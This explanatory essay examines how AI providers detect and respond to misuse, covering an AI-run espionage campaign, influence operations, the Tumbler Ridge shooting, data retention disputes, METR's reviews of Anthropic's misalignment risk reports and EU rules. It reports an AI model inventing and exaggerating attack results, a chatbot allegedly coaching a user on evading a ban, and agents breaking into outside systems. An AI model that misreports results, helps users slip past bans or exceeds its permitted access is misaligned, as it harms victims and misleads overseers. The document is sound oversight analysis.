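In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that customers were using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The attackers had misled Claude about who they were. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude then did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The activity went on long enough to trigger detection.

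Anthropic investigated for ten days and banned accounts as it identified them, without waiting to understand the whole operation. It has not published when the attacks began, so outsiders can't tell how long they ran before the first ban. The attacks were fast; in one example, Claude took one to four hours to find a flaw and get into a system, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work. An attacker whose account was found only on the tenth day could have done a lot of damage by then.

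The attackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of break-ins. It notified the authorities and industry partners, and shared information with affected organisations "where appropriate", but did not say how many it had warned.

Those warnings mattered because the attackers had apparently handed their access to some victims' systems to other teams. Closing a Claude account doesn't remove an intruder from someone else's network. The victim has to find the intruder and remove it. Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, and most of the group's other tools were free and publicly available.

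Some security researchers were sceptical of the report. Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group doubted that attackers could get so much more out of a model than ordinary users could. Kevin Beaumont criticised it for omitting technical indicators, such as network addresses, that would let defenders look for the same intruder. Anthropic also did not name any victims, so outsiders could not check its account.

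Anthropic's own findings partly support the sceptics. Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, such as passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check everything. But the basic claim that a model can carry out most of a break-in by itself looks less surprising now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face, in July 2026, with no human attacker directing them.

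### What OpenAI found behind two propaganda campaigns

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts, one from Russia and the other from Iran. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* also describes the fake institutions and identities behind the accounts, and how widely their stories had spread.

The Russian operators had mostly used ChatGPT to write progress reports for their superiors. Some of these discussed wages, hiring and firing at the Social Research Center, a supposed think tank in Latin America. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers concluded from these details that the operators probably controlled the centre, through an invented leader called Mia Clark. Its employees in Latin America apparently did not know they were working for Russians. *OpenAI says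 it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) adds that these employees, rather than ChatGPT, seem to have produced much of what the centre published.

People exaggerate in reports to their bosses, so OpenAI compared the operators' claims with public evidence. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the operators had taken credit for some events they did not cause. Other claims had more support. The operators wrote that they had impersonated a Peruvian education authority and tricked schools into holding activities about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis. A Peruvian outlet had reported one such event. A Polish article about it then led a member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera.

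The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets, starting in July 2025. Antoniuk notes that one outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators' social media comments attracted little attention. OpenAI thought the work looked like a commercial contractor's but could not identify who was behind it.

OpenAI rates the impact of such campaigns from 1 to 6, and most score 1 or 2. It gave the Iranian campaign a 4 and the Russian one a 5, partly because some of the false stories had prompted fact-checks and official denials. In Bolivia, for example, the government had to deny a fake recording about an imminent state of emergency and a water cut-off in La Paz. A denial is decent evidence that a story spread, but not of how many people believed it.

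The ban itself probably did little to hinder the operators. They were already using VPNs to get round OpenAI's block on their countries, and they could do the same with new accounts. The think tank could also keep its staff. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes an earlier Russian operation that OpenAI had exposed in October 2024 and caught using its models again a year later. The Stop News operators had also tried other companies' AI tools.

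Publishing the findings put pressure on parts of the campaigns that OpenAI did not control. Middle East Monitor, a British outlet that had run at least 21 of the Iranian articles, has since removed the fake authors' pages. Posts by another invented author were still on the US site Daily Kos when NPR reported on them. Sharing information privately can also help. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* describes how Meta acted against Facebook and Instagram activity related to a separate campaign after reviewing information from OpenAI.

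### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed six people at a school, five of them students, before killing herself. About 25 others were injured.

OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, after its automated system flagged the account and staff reviewed whether to close it and whether to tell the police. The family of an injured girl alleges in a lawsuit that the system flagged "gun violence activity and planning", according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

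Two weeks after the shooting, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for a police referral. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports that OpenAI has confirmed staff considered a referral. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* gives a more damaging version, in which about a dozen employees reviewed the account, some wanted to contact the police, and company leaders decided against it. Edelson is a law firm representing the plaintiffs, so it has an interest in that version.

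The word "imminent" may have mattered more than any individual's judgement. The attack came almost eight months after the ban, so even a reviewer who was sure that Van Rootselaar was dangerous could have correctly concluded that she was not about to attack anyone. Requiring an imminent threat reduces needless police visits, but it will miss people who talk about violence long before they commit it.

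After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened a second ChatGPT account, although OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who returned. The company found the account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police. MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026), summarising an investigation in the magazine *Mother Jones*, reports that ChatGPT had given her tips on avoiding another ban. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) notes that the magazine did not describe its sources.

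Investigators also believe she had help. In October 2026, US authorities charged a 30-year-old man from Washington state with conspiring to commit murder. KIRO 7's *Bellingham man charged with conspiring to commit murder* (2026) reports that he allegedly communicated with her often in the six months before the shooting, a period that began after the ban. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. suspect conspired with Tumbler Ridge killer* (2026), the FBI says he gave her advice, money and encouragement. No court has ruled on the charge. If police had visited her in June 2025, they might have found no trace of him. The strongest argument for an early referral is therefore that it could have led police to monitor her.

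### What OpenAI and Canada did next

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had loosened its criteria for telling the police. A user no longer has to mention a target, a weapon and a time before staff can treat a threat as serious, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. She said that under the new criteria OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June.

In her letter, she dated the work with experts to "several months ago", so it probably began before the shooting. She did not mention any review of accounts that OpenAI had banned under the old criteria. Such a review might have brought Van Rootselaar back to the company's attention while she was still using her second account. It would take far less work than watching every user more closely, because it would cover only people who staff had already decided broke the rules on violence.

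OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and referrals to local helplines. Its leaders later apologised for not alerting the authorities.

In September, British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The province's attorney general also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). In a separate investigation, the province's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to hand over documents. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that the company has asked a court to review that order. More than eight months after the shooting, the commissioner was still trying to get the documents.

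### What a provider can find out by itself

To close an account, a provider only has to decide that the customer broke the rules. Finding out what else is going on takes more evidence, and the provider has only some of it.

| Question | Useful evidence | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the person mean it? | Conversations over several weeks, access to weapons, what family or teachers have noticed | The provider for the conversations, police for the rest |
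| Are there other accounts? | Payment details, devices, connection records, similar prompts | Each provider for its own service |
| Is anyone else involved? | Phones, private messages, money transfers | Mostly police |
| Who are the victims? | Records of what an AI agent did, the victims' own system logs | The provider and the victims together |

In the espionage case, Anthropic could identify many of the victims because Claude had carried out the attacks and left a record of them. In the Russian case, the operators had described their organisation in reports that OpenAI could read. Van Rootselaar's chats apparently gave reviewers much less information, and only people outside OpenAI could have checked whether she had a gun.

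A ban can also make these questions harder to answer. The customer learns that someone has noticed, and investigators lose any further conversations they might have learned from. The provider could leave the account open and watch it, but it would then be knowingly serving a person it thinks may be dangerous. For a suspected attacker, it makes more sense to save the records and contact the police before or while closing the account. Spies and propagandists pose a similar problem, though Anthropic evidently thought that stopping the break-ins mattered more than what it might have learned by watching longer.

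### When to tell the police

The case for reporting more users rests on events like Tumbler Ridge, where a provider had a warning months before anyone died, and on some apparent successes. In March 2026, a 25-year-old man in Florida repeatedly told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He described where she spent her time and how he planned to kill her. Park Ji-eun (2026), writing for the South Korean outlet iNews24, reports that OpenAI alerted the FBI and local police arrested him. He pleaded guilty, and the court gave him eight years' probation.

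His lawyer said he did not own any guns, so nobody can be sure that OpenAI's report saved a life. A threat with a named victim and a deadline would have met even the old criteria, so the case supports reporting explicit plans but is little evidence on whether to report the vaguer conversations that the new criteria are meant to catch.

Conversations that seem dangerous are hard to judge. Grenada Chronicle's *The chatbot murder guide* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera article, quotes Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, as saying that current models can't reliably tell a hypothetical conversation from one likely to lead to harm. He gives the examples of a novelist working out a murder plot and a student researching dangerous pathogens. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a user to San Francisco police over apparent threats against its chief executive. The man told a newspaper he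 had been joking, and the police did not charge him.

Attackers are also very rare among the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT, so even an accurate screening system will flag mostly harmless people. Suppose that a service has 500 million users, of whom 500 are planning an attack. Its software catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags only one in every 10,000 other users. These numbers are invented, but they show the difficulty:

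| Stage | Real planners | Harmless users |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by software | 450 | About 50,000 |
| Reported, if reviewers pass on 80% of the planners and 1% of the others | 360 | About 500 |
| Reported, if reviewers pass on 80% of the planners and 5% of the others | 360 | About 2,500 |

With the more careful reviewers, about two in five reports concern a real planner, compared with about one in eight with the others. The skill and number of reviewers therefore greatly affect how many innocent people the police visit. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it is supposed to read. Looser criteria would give such a team more borderline cases and probably less time for each.

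A mistaken report can do harm. Edelson quotes OpenAI's argument that officers who turn up unannounced may cause "distress" to a young person. People may also stop telling a chatbot about violent or suicidal thoughts if they expect that to bring the police, and then the chatbot can't calm them down or direct them to help. This is plausible, but OpenAI's letter contains no estimate of how many people would stop. The police would want to know about some of them.

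Jenin Younes, a US civil liberties lawyer quoted in the same Al Jazeera article, thinks that forcing companies to build a surveillance system is "probably a bridge too far", though she accepts that AI may make mass killings easier. Her objection is stronger against a duty to search everyone's chats than against a duty to report what staff have already read. OpenAI was already scanning chats, and its reviewers had read enough of Van Rootselaar's to ban her. But the narrower duty gives a company a reason to read less, since it can't be punished for ignoring a threat it never saw.

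Pressure to report is nonetheless growing. AsiaOne's *US prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 a coalition of US prosecutors urged OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies to expand their safeguards against the planning of gun violence. The companies' practice also varies by type of threat. Lee Won-ji (2026), writing in South Korea's Electronic Times and citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI suspended users who had asked about biological weapons and poisons but did not notify investigators. Many of those users may have been students or just curious. Even so, a company that considers such questions serious enough to suspend someone should be able to explain why nobody outside the company needs to know.

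British Columbia's lawsuit may settle part of the dispute. It relies on California law, where courts have held since *Tarasoff* in 1976 that a psychotherapist must take reasonable steps to protect someone a patient seriously threatens. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) notes that no court has applied a duty to warn to an AI company. A therapist knows the patient and usually has a particular victim to protect, whereas OpenAI had a stranger's chats, which it says showed no imminent plan. If the province wins anyway, providers will probably report many more people, because they could owe large damages for a missed attack and would pay almost nothing for a needless police visit.

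## The dispute over keeping records of AI use

A provider can investigate a customer's past conduct only if someone has kept a record of it. Many businesses use AI models with zero data retention (ZDR), which means the provider does not store their prompts or the model's answers after processing them. In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering ZDR for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 because it thought it could not catch serious misuse without records. Business customers objected, and Anthropic changed its policy in less than three months.

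Behind this dispute is a wider argument that records and internal oversight limit harm more than the power to shut a service down:

1. Most misuse shows only across many requests.
2. A halt takes effect only after someone has detected the misuse.
3. Only records show whom the misuse harmed, and how.
4. A provider can restart a service safely only if it knows what went wrong.
5. A shutdown power is therefore weak if nobody keeps records.

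Anthropic comes closest to holding this view. Both it and OpenAI defend a milder version of the first step, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for more oversight inside AI companies. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes a September essay in which Amodei wanted outside evaluators to have employee-level access and called this "the key step for verifiability" of any promise to pace AI development. Neither company goes as far as the conclusion in step 5 when explaining its data policy.

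### Misuse that appears only as a pattern

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one will get through. Spying and extortion campaigns can also look harmless when each request is viewed separately. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds the examples of attackers who divide their work among several accounts, and agents that continue after a user tells them to stop.

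A calculation with invented numbers shows why it helps to look for patterns across requests. Suppose a classifier finds 1% of an ordinary customer's requests suspicious and 5% of an attacker's. If the provider flagged customers after a single suspicious request, it would flag 87% of ordinary customers within 200 requests. If it waited for eight suspicious requests out of 200, it would flag about one in 1,000 ordinary customers and still catch nearly four in five attackers. Real requests are less independent of one another than the calculation assumes, so the true gain would be smaller.

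The provider could do this without storing prompts, by keeping a running total for each account and deleting the text. But it would need the text to check whether the flags were right, or to search for a technique that the classifier had missed, such as the Amazon researchers' method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. An attacker who spread requests across ten accounts would also evade the per-account totals.

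Neither company claims that most misuse is of this kind or estimates the share. Anthropic refers to "some attacks" and OpenAI to "some serious risks". One message can be enough, as with the Florida man who told ChatGPT who he would kill and by when. The first step of the argument is sound for organised attacks but unproven for misuse in general.

### What Anthropic stored, and who could read it

The rule took effect on 9 June 2026, the day the two models came out. It covered every prompt and answer, whether the customer bought access from Anthropic or through a cloud company. Data from customers of Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud stayed in those companies' systems. Nothing changed for chat subscribers, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. Businesses could keep zero data retention for older Claude models and turn on storage only in the workspaces where they wanted the new ones.

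Automated systems scanned the stored text for signs of harm. By default, nobody at Anthropic could read it. If the systems flagged something, one of a small group of approved reviewers could open it. A tamper-proof log recorded each time they did, and reviewers could not keep an entry out of it. Such a log discourages snooping if somebody other than the reviewers checks it, and Anthropic offered eligible customers an access log of their own.

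The company deleted the data automatically after 30 days, except for what its safety systems had flagged and what the law required it to keep. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes 30 days as a minimum and also exempts data under a safety investigation.

### Why businesses objected

Many regulated companies could not use the new models. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, names banks, healthcare providers and law firms, and reports that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use. Her claim that retaining the data breaches the GDPR is too sweeping, since the GDPR allows storage for a proper purpose and a limited time. However, a company does have to justify each outside firm that holds personal data for it.

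Anthropic summarises its customers' practical complaints in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Before a bank lets another company store its data, it has to notify its own customers and amend its contracts. Strict rules also limit who may read privileged legal papers, unpublished financial information or drug safety reports, and Anthropic's reviewers are not among those allowed. Most of these businesses accepted that someone should monitor for misuse, and already monitored their own employees for it, but they objected to Anthropic storing and reading the data.

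Customers could also switch to another provider. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* called the rule "a big unforced error" because OpenAI and other rivals still offered zero data retention. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, predicted that Anthropic would change course once it saw the effect on its revenue. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that Anthropic makes most of its money from businesses and was expecting to sell shares to the public. A provider that is the only one to adopt a safety rule can lose customers over it, and any misuse among those customers moves to a competitor that keeps fewer records.

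### Leaving the records with the customer

On 19 August 2026, OpenAI offered an alternative called Private Safety Processing. Prompts and answers stay on the customer's own systems, or on OpenAI's systems in encrypted form. Only the customer has the keys to the encrypted text, so OpenAI's staff cannot read it. Software examines related requests together for patterns of misuse. If it finds one, the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI learns only the type and severity of the activity.

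OpenAI can act on that alert, for example by restricting the account. The customer can then check its own records and share some of them if it wants to appeal. The ban on human review has one exception. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse, because US law requires it to report them.

OpenAI announced the design before publishing the technical details, which it promised for September. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that until then nobody outside OpenAI could check the central claim that the system can follow a pattern across requests without anyone at the company reading them. No matter who holds the keys to the stored copy, the customer has to trust the software that handles the text during analysis.

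Anthropic followed on 1 September with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, designed with more than 100 customers, including the largest US banks. A business can store its activity data in its own cloud account, under its own keys and access rules. Anthropic's software analyses a moving window of that data for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs that someone is using stolen login details. It sends any alerts to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the customer's security team must now staff the alert queue.

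The table compares what each arrangement leaves for an investigator.

| Arrangement | Location of prompts and answers | Who receives an alert | What the provider's investigators can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary zero data retention | Deleted after processing, unless the customer keeps a copy | The provider, about single requests | Account details and past alerts |
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | Anthropic or the cloud company selling the model | Anthropic's approved reviewers | All text from the past 30 days, and flagged text for longer |
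| Private Safety Processing | The customer, or OpenAI under the customer's keys | The customer in full; OpenAI gets type and severity | Type and severity of past alerts, plus any text the customer shares |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with all its options turned on | The customer's cloud account | The customer | Any text the customer shares |

Both new designs work best when the customer is a victim. If a thief steals a bank's login details, the bank wants to know what the thief did, and it has the full text. The designs work worst when the customer, or whoever runs its security team, is responsible for the misuse and could ignore the alert, refuse to share the records or delete them. The Stack reports that Anthropic's customers also set their own retention periods, so one company may have a year of records and another only a few weeks. The police could get a court order for whatever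 remains, but they would first need a reason to seek one.

OpenAI's design has an advantage here, because the company still receives a warning it can act on. Anthropic did not explain in its announcement what it would do if a customer ignored an alert. The risk is probably modest for large banks, which have their own regulators. It would be greater for an obscure company that qualified.

Anthropic planned to introduce the new system in phases during the autumn, and until then it let eligible customers use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with zero data retention. In June it had treated stored records as necessary for detecting the most serious misuse, yet by September it was willing to do without them for months for some customers. It may have judged that these customers were unlikely to misuse the models, but commercial pressure is at least as good an explanation. Ordinary subscribers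 did not get the new option.

### The court order to keep ChatGPT's logs

The businesses had reason to fear that stored data might reach strangers. In 2023 the New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, and other news publishers brought similar cases. The publishers wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles, and suspected that people who used it to get round paywalls were especially likely to delete their chats. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted.

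OpenAI normally erased a deleted chat within 30 days, but the order required it to keep such chats indefinitely, including those that users had deleted because they contained medical questions or family secrets. The order applied to free and paying consumers and to many software developers, almost none of whom were involved in the lawsuit. It did not affect customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had no logs to preserve for them. OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could access the preserved data.

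A district judge upheld the order in June 2025. OpenAI's duty to save new chats ended that September, but it had to keep most of what it had already saved. Wang later ordered it to give the publishers 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld that order in January 2026. Removing names reduces the danger to users but does not eliminate it, because people often describe themselves in their chats.

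A court changed the deletion date for a purpose the users had not considered; no leak or dishonest employee was involved. Anthropic's 30-day rule had the same exception for data it was legally required to keep. If the records were moved into the customer's cloud account, a court could still demand them, but the customer would receive the demand directly and could contest it.

### Finding victims and causes

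Records are most useful for reconstructing what an AI agent did. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. It found three cases in which Claude had got into other organisations' systems without permission. An outside company had set up the tests, and Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access.

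That search missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff noticed them in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude read those. The wider search found no other case as serious, and Anthropic has notified everyone affected.

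Shutting Claude down in August would not have identified any of the four victims. The search also shows how long investigators may need records to be kept. The January break-in went unnoticed for at least six months, and OpenAI took up to 54 days to find its agent's break-in at the Australian Medicare portal. Both companies were searching their own internal runs, so the customer rule did not apply. If a customer's agent had done the same thing without triggering an alarm, Anthropic would have deleted the evidence after 30 days.

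A victim can discover the harm without the provider's records, though, as Hugging Face did when it found its intruders. Those records matter most when the victim has poor monitoring, as Services Australia apparently did.

The claim that a halt takes effect only after detection has clearer exceptions. By taking its internal tests off the internet, Anthropic prevents some bad actions that nobody has detected. A limit on how much an agent can spend does the same. Detection also does not always depend on the provider's records. Amazon's researchers, for example, found the hole in Fable 5's safeguards through testing.

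Whether operators need to know the cause of a failure before restarting depends on what went wrong. A market panic can pass by itself, but a software fault persists, as OpenAI found when it restarted its ExploitGym tests too soon. The people who decided to resume the tests lacked information that some of their colleagues already had, so storing more records would not have prevented the mistake.

### The people who read the records

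Companies turn records into decisions through internal oversight, and monitoring is the part of it they describe in most detail. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers of the company's own models, distinguishes software that reviews Claude's actions after they happen from measures that can block an action, such as classifiers, sealed test environments and checks on new code. Reviewing actions afterwards disrupts normal work less, but it cannot prevent the actions under review.

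A company also needs an incident team with the authority to stop a system without first persuading the executive whose product this would interrupt. OpenAI's on-call staff let the ExploitGym tests continue after the alert in June, but the company's 30-minute rule now makes a pause the default.

Employees who disagree with a decision need a safe way to report it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing safety staff who warn of a catastrophic risk, and requires the largest developers to run an anonymous reporting channel. But a risk counts as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, so an OpenAI employee who had wanted to warn the police about the Tumbler Ridge attacker would probably not have been protected.

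All of these people work for the company they are supposed to restrain, which is the main reason for bringing in outside evaluators.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's August risk report concluded that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning unintended aims. METR gave its view on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such a catastrophe, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training.

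They were much less satisfied with how Anthropic reached its conclusion. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who read only the public report would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much, and the argument for records relies on monitoring more than on any other part of internal oversight.

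Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not examine the monitoring system. Anthropic had the right to block publication or remove passages, but did neither.

METR had much more access for two reports it published on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought the models could plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. A company has reasons to interpret such a threshold in its own favor, so an outsider's different interpretation is useful even if it is wrong.

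The companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how little of this the public can check. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the cuts and describe many of them, so readers know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

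### Evaluators inside the companies

The greater access came from an agreement that Anthropic announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and can use many of its internal tools. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, stresses that Anthropic cannot veto their reports, although it could veto the earlier review. Anthropic can still require narrow redactions. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture also evaluate Anthropic's work, but they have less access and more limited rights to publish.

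OpenAI announced similar agreements in mid-November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation examines an agreed set of questions and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, rejects the comparison because a bank supervisor has legal powers, while METR has only the access that Anthropic grants and can take away. SE Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it assesses. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to staff at AI companies, and that its shared research centre also hosts some of those staff. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

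The criticism appeared a month before Anthropic published its terms, which address part of it by giving METR the right to publish without a veto. METR's willingness to call Anthropic's report inadequate is also some evidence of its independence. But the criticism about legal powers still applies. If METR's staff saw a dangerous test under way, they could warn Anthropic and later tell the public but could not order anyone to stop it.

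Evaluators also need to be able to use the access they are given. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, as saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well. Six people cannot read everything that thousands of employees and their agents produce, so they will depend heavily on Anthropic's own tools to decide where to look.

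### What records cannot do

A critic of the argument can point out that a record does not stop anything. Knight Capital's staff watched the unwanted positions build up but had no ready way to stop the router. A provider with perfect logs and no switch could likewise document the damage but not stop it.

Records also go unread. One person reading the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic's software picked out, at one minute each, would have needed more than 75 working years. Anthropic used Claude instead, which is the only practical way to read so many, but this means using a model to check the behavior of models much like it. Claude could miss the same things that its developers' tests miss. Stored records speed up detection only if people or reliable software check them promptly.

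The stored text is a target for thieves. One critic called the Consolidated Audit Trail a honeypot, and a collection of AI prompts can reveal more than a list of trades. Defenders use Mythos 5 to look for flaws in their own software, so its logs may describe flaws that nobody has repaired yet. A thief who stole 30 days of those logs would have a list of places to attack. Keeping each customer's data in its own cloud account avoids one enormous store but relies on every customer's security.

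Governments and employers could misuse the records too. Records kept to find people making weapons can also be searched for people who criticise a government. Limits on how the records may be used, prompt deletion and access logs help, but the New York case shows that a court can override at least one of these safeguards.

Unless outsiders can see the records, only the company can review its own decisions. OpenAI's reviewers read the Tumbler Ridge attacker's chats and chose not to call the police, and nobody outside the company could question that decision until people had died. A government with the power to shut down a service can at least act without the company's agreement.

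These objections refute the general claim that records matter more than shutdown. The switch matters more when the danger is fast and visible, as it was at Knight. But when misuse is slow or hidden, an official with a switch and no records won't know when to use it, whom to warn or whether it is safe to restart.

Automatic deletion also continues while a service is offline. Anthropic's 18-day suspension ended before the first prompts were due for deletion, but by the end of a 60-day suspension the same rule would have deleted every unflagged record of how people had used the model. An official who orders a shutdown therefore has to order the company to preserve its records at the same time, as the European Commission did with X over Grok and as the proposed US AI Kill Switch Act would require. The EU's logging duties for high-risk AI systems require records before anything has gone wrong.

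## Rules already in force in the European Union and China

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law, provides for a stop button, logging, deadlines for reporting incidents and several powers to take AI off the market. Most of those powers took effect in August 2026, but the EU decided in July 2026 to postpone the stop button and logging requirements until at least December 2027. Under Chinese rules in force since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public must stop unlawful output, keep records of users who break the law and report them, and officials can suspend the service.

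### The stop button and the logs

Both duties cover only high-risk AI systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are used for sensitive tasks, such as sorting job applications, deciding who gets a loan or helping to run a power grid. Others are safety components of regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. A general chatbot is not high-risk merely because it is powerful, so these duties would not have applied to Claude Fable 5 as Anthropic sold it to the public.

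*Article 14*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them while they run. Those people must be able to ignore or reverse a system's output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. Reaching a safe state is the hard part for engineers. Software that balances supply on a power grid could do more damage by stopping suddenly than by running badly for another minute, so the designer has to decide beforehand what takes over.

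The button is for the deployer, the business or public body that uses the system. *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. If a deployer has reason to think that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay. This threshold is low because the deployer does not need proof. But each deployer stops only its own use, and the others continue until they notice the problem or hear about it.

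Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lives. The logs must help people spot dangerous situations and monitor the system after it is sold. The Act lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked it. For other high-risk systems, the provider must work out which events are relevant, and the log need not contain every prompt and answer.

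Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless data protection law provides otherwise. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* gives the same minimum for providers. Six months would have covered the 54 days OpenAI took to find its agent's break-in at the Australian Medicare portal, but it might have been slightly too short for the January break-in that Anthropic found in August.

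### Reporting an incident without destroying the evidence

*Article 73* sets deadlines for providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, counted from when the provider or deployer becomes aware of them:

| Incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents, such as serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days |

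The provider must report sooner if it establishes a likely link between its system and the incident, and it may send an incomplete report first. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, but none of these deadlines helps if nobody notices the incident.

The provider must also investigate without delay. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause, but it does not need their permission. A company could therefore halt a faulty system at once, but would have to contact the authorities before retraining it. This rule is sensible for AI because a new version of a model may no longer show the behaviour that investigators want to examine.

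### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for sensitive uses and on 2 August 2027 for regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Lawmakers said that technical standards were late and that many countries had not set up the bodies needed to apply the rules. The European Commission also missed its 2 August 2025 deadline for guidance on incident reports and published only a draft on 26 September, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025).

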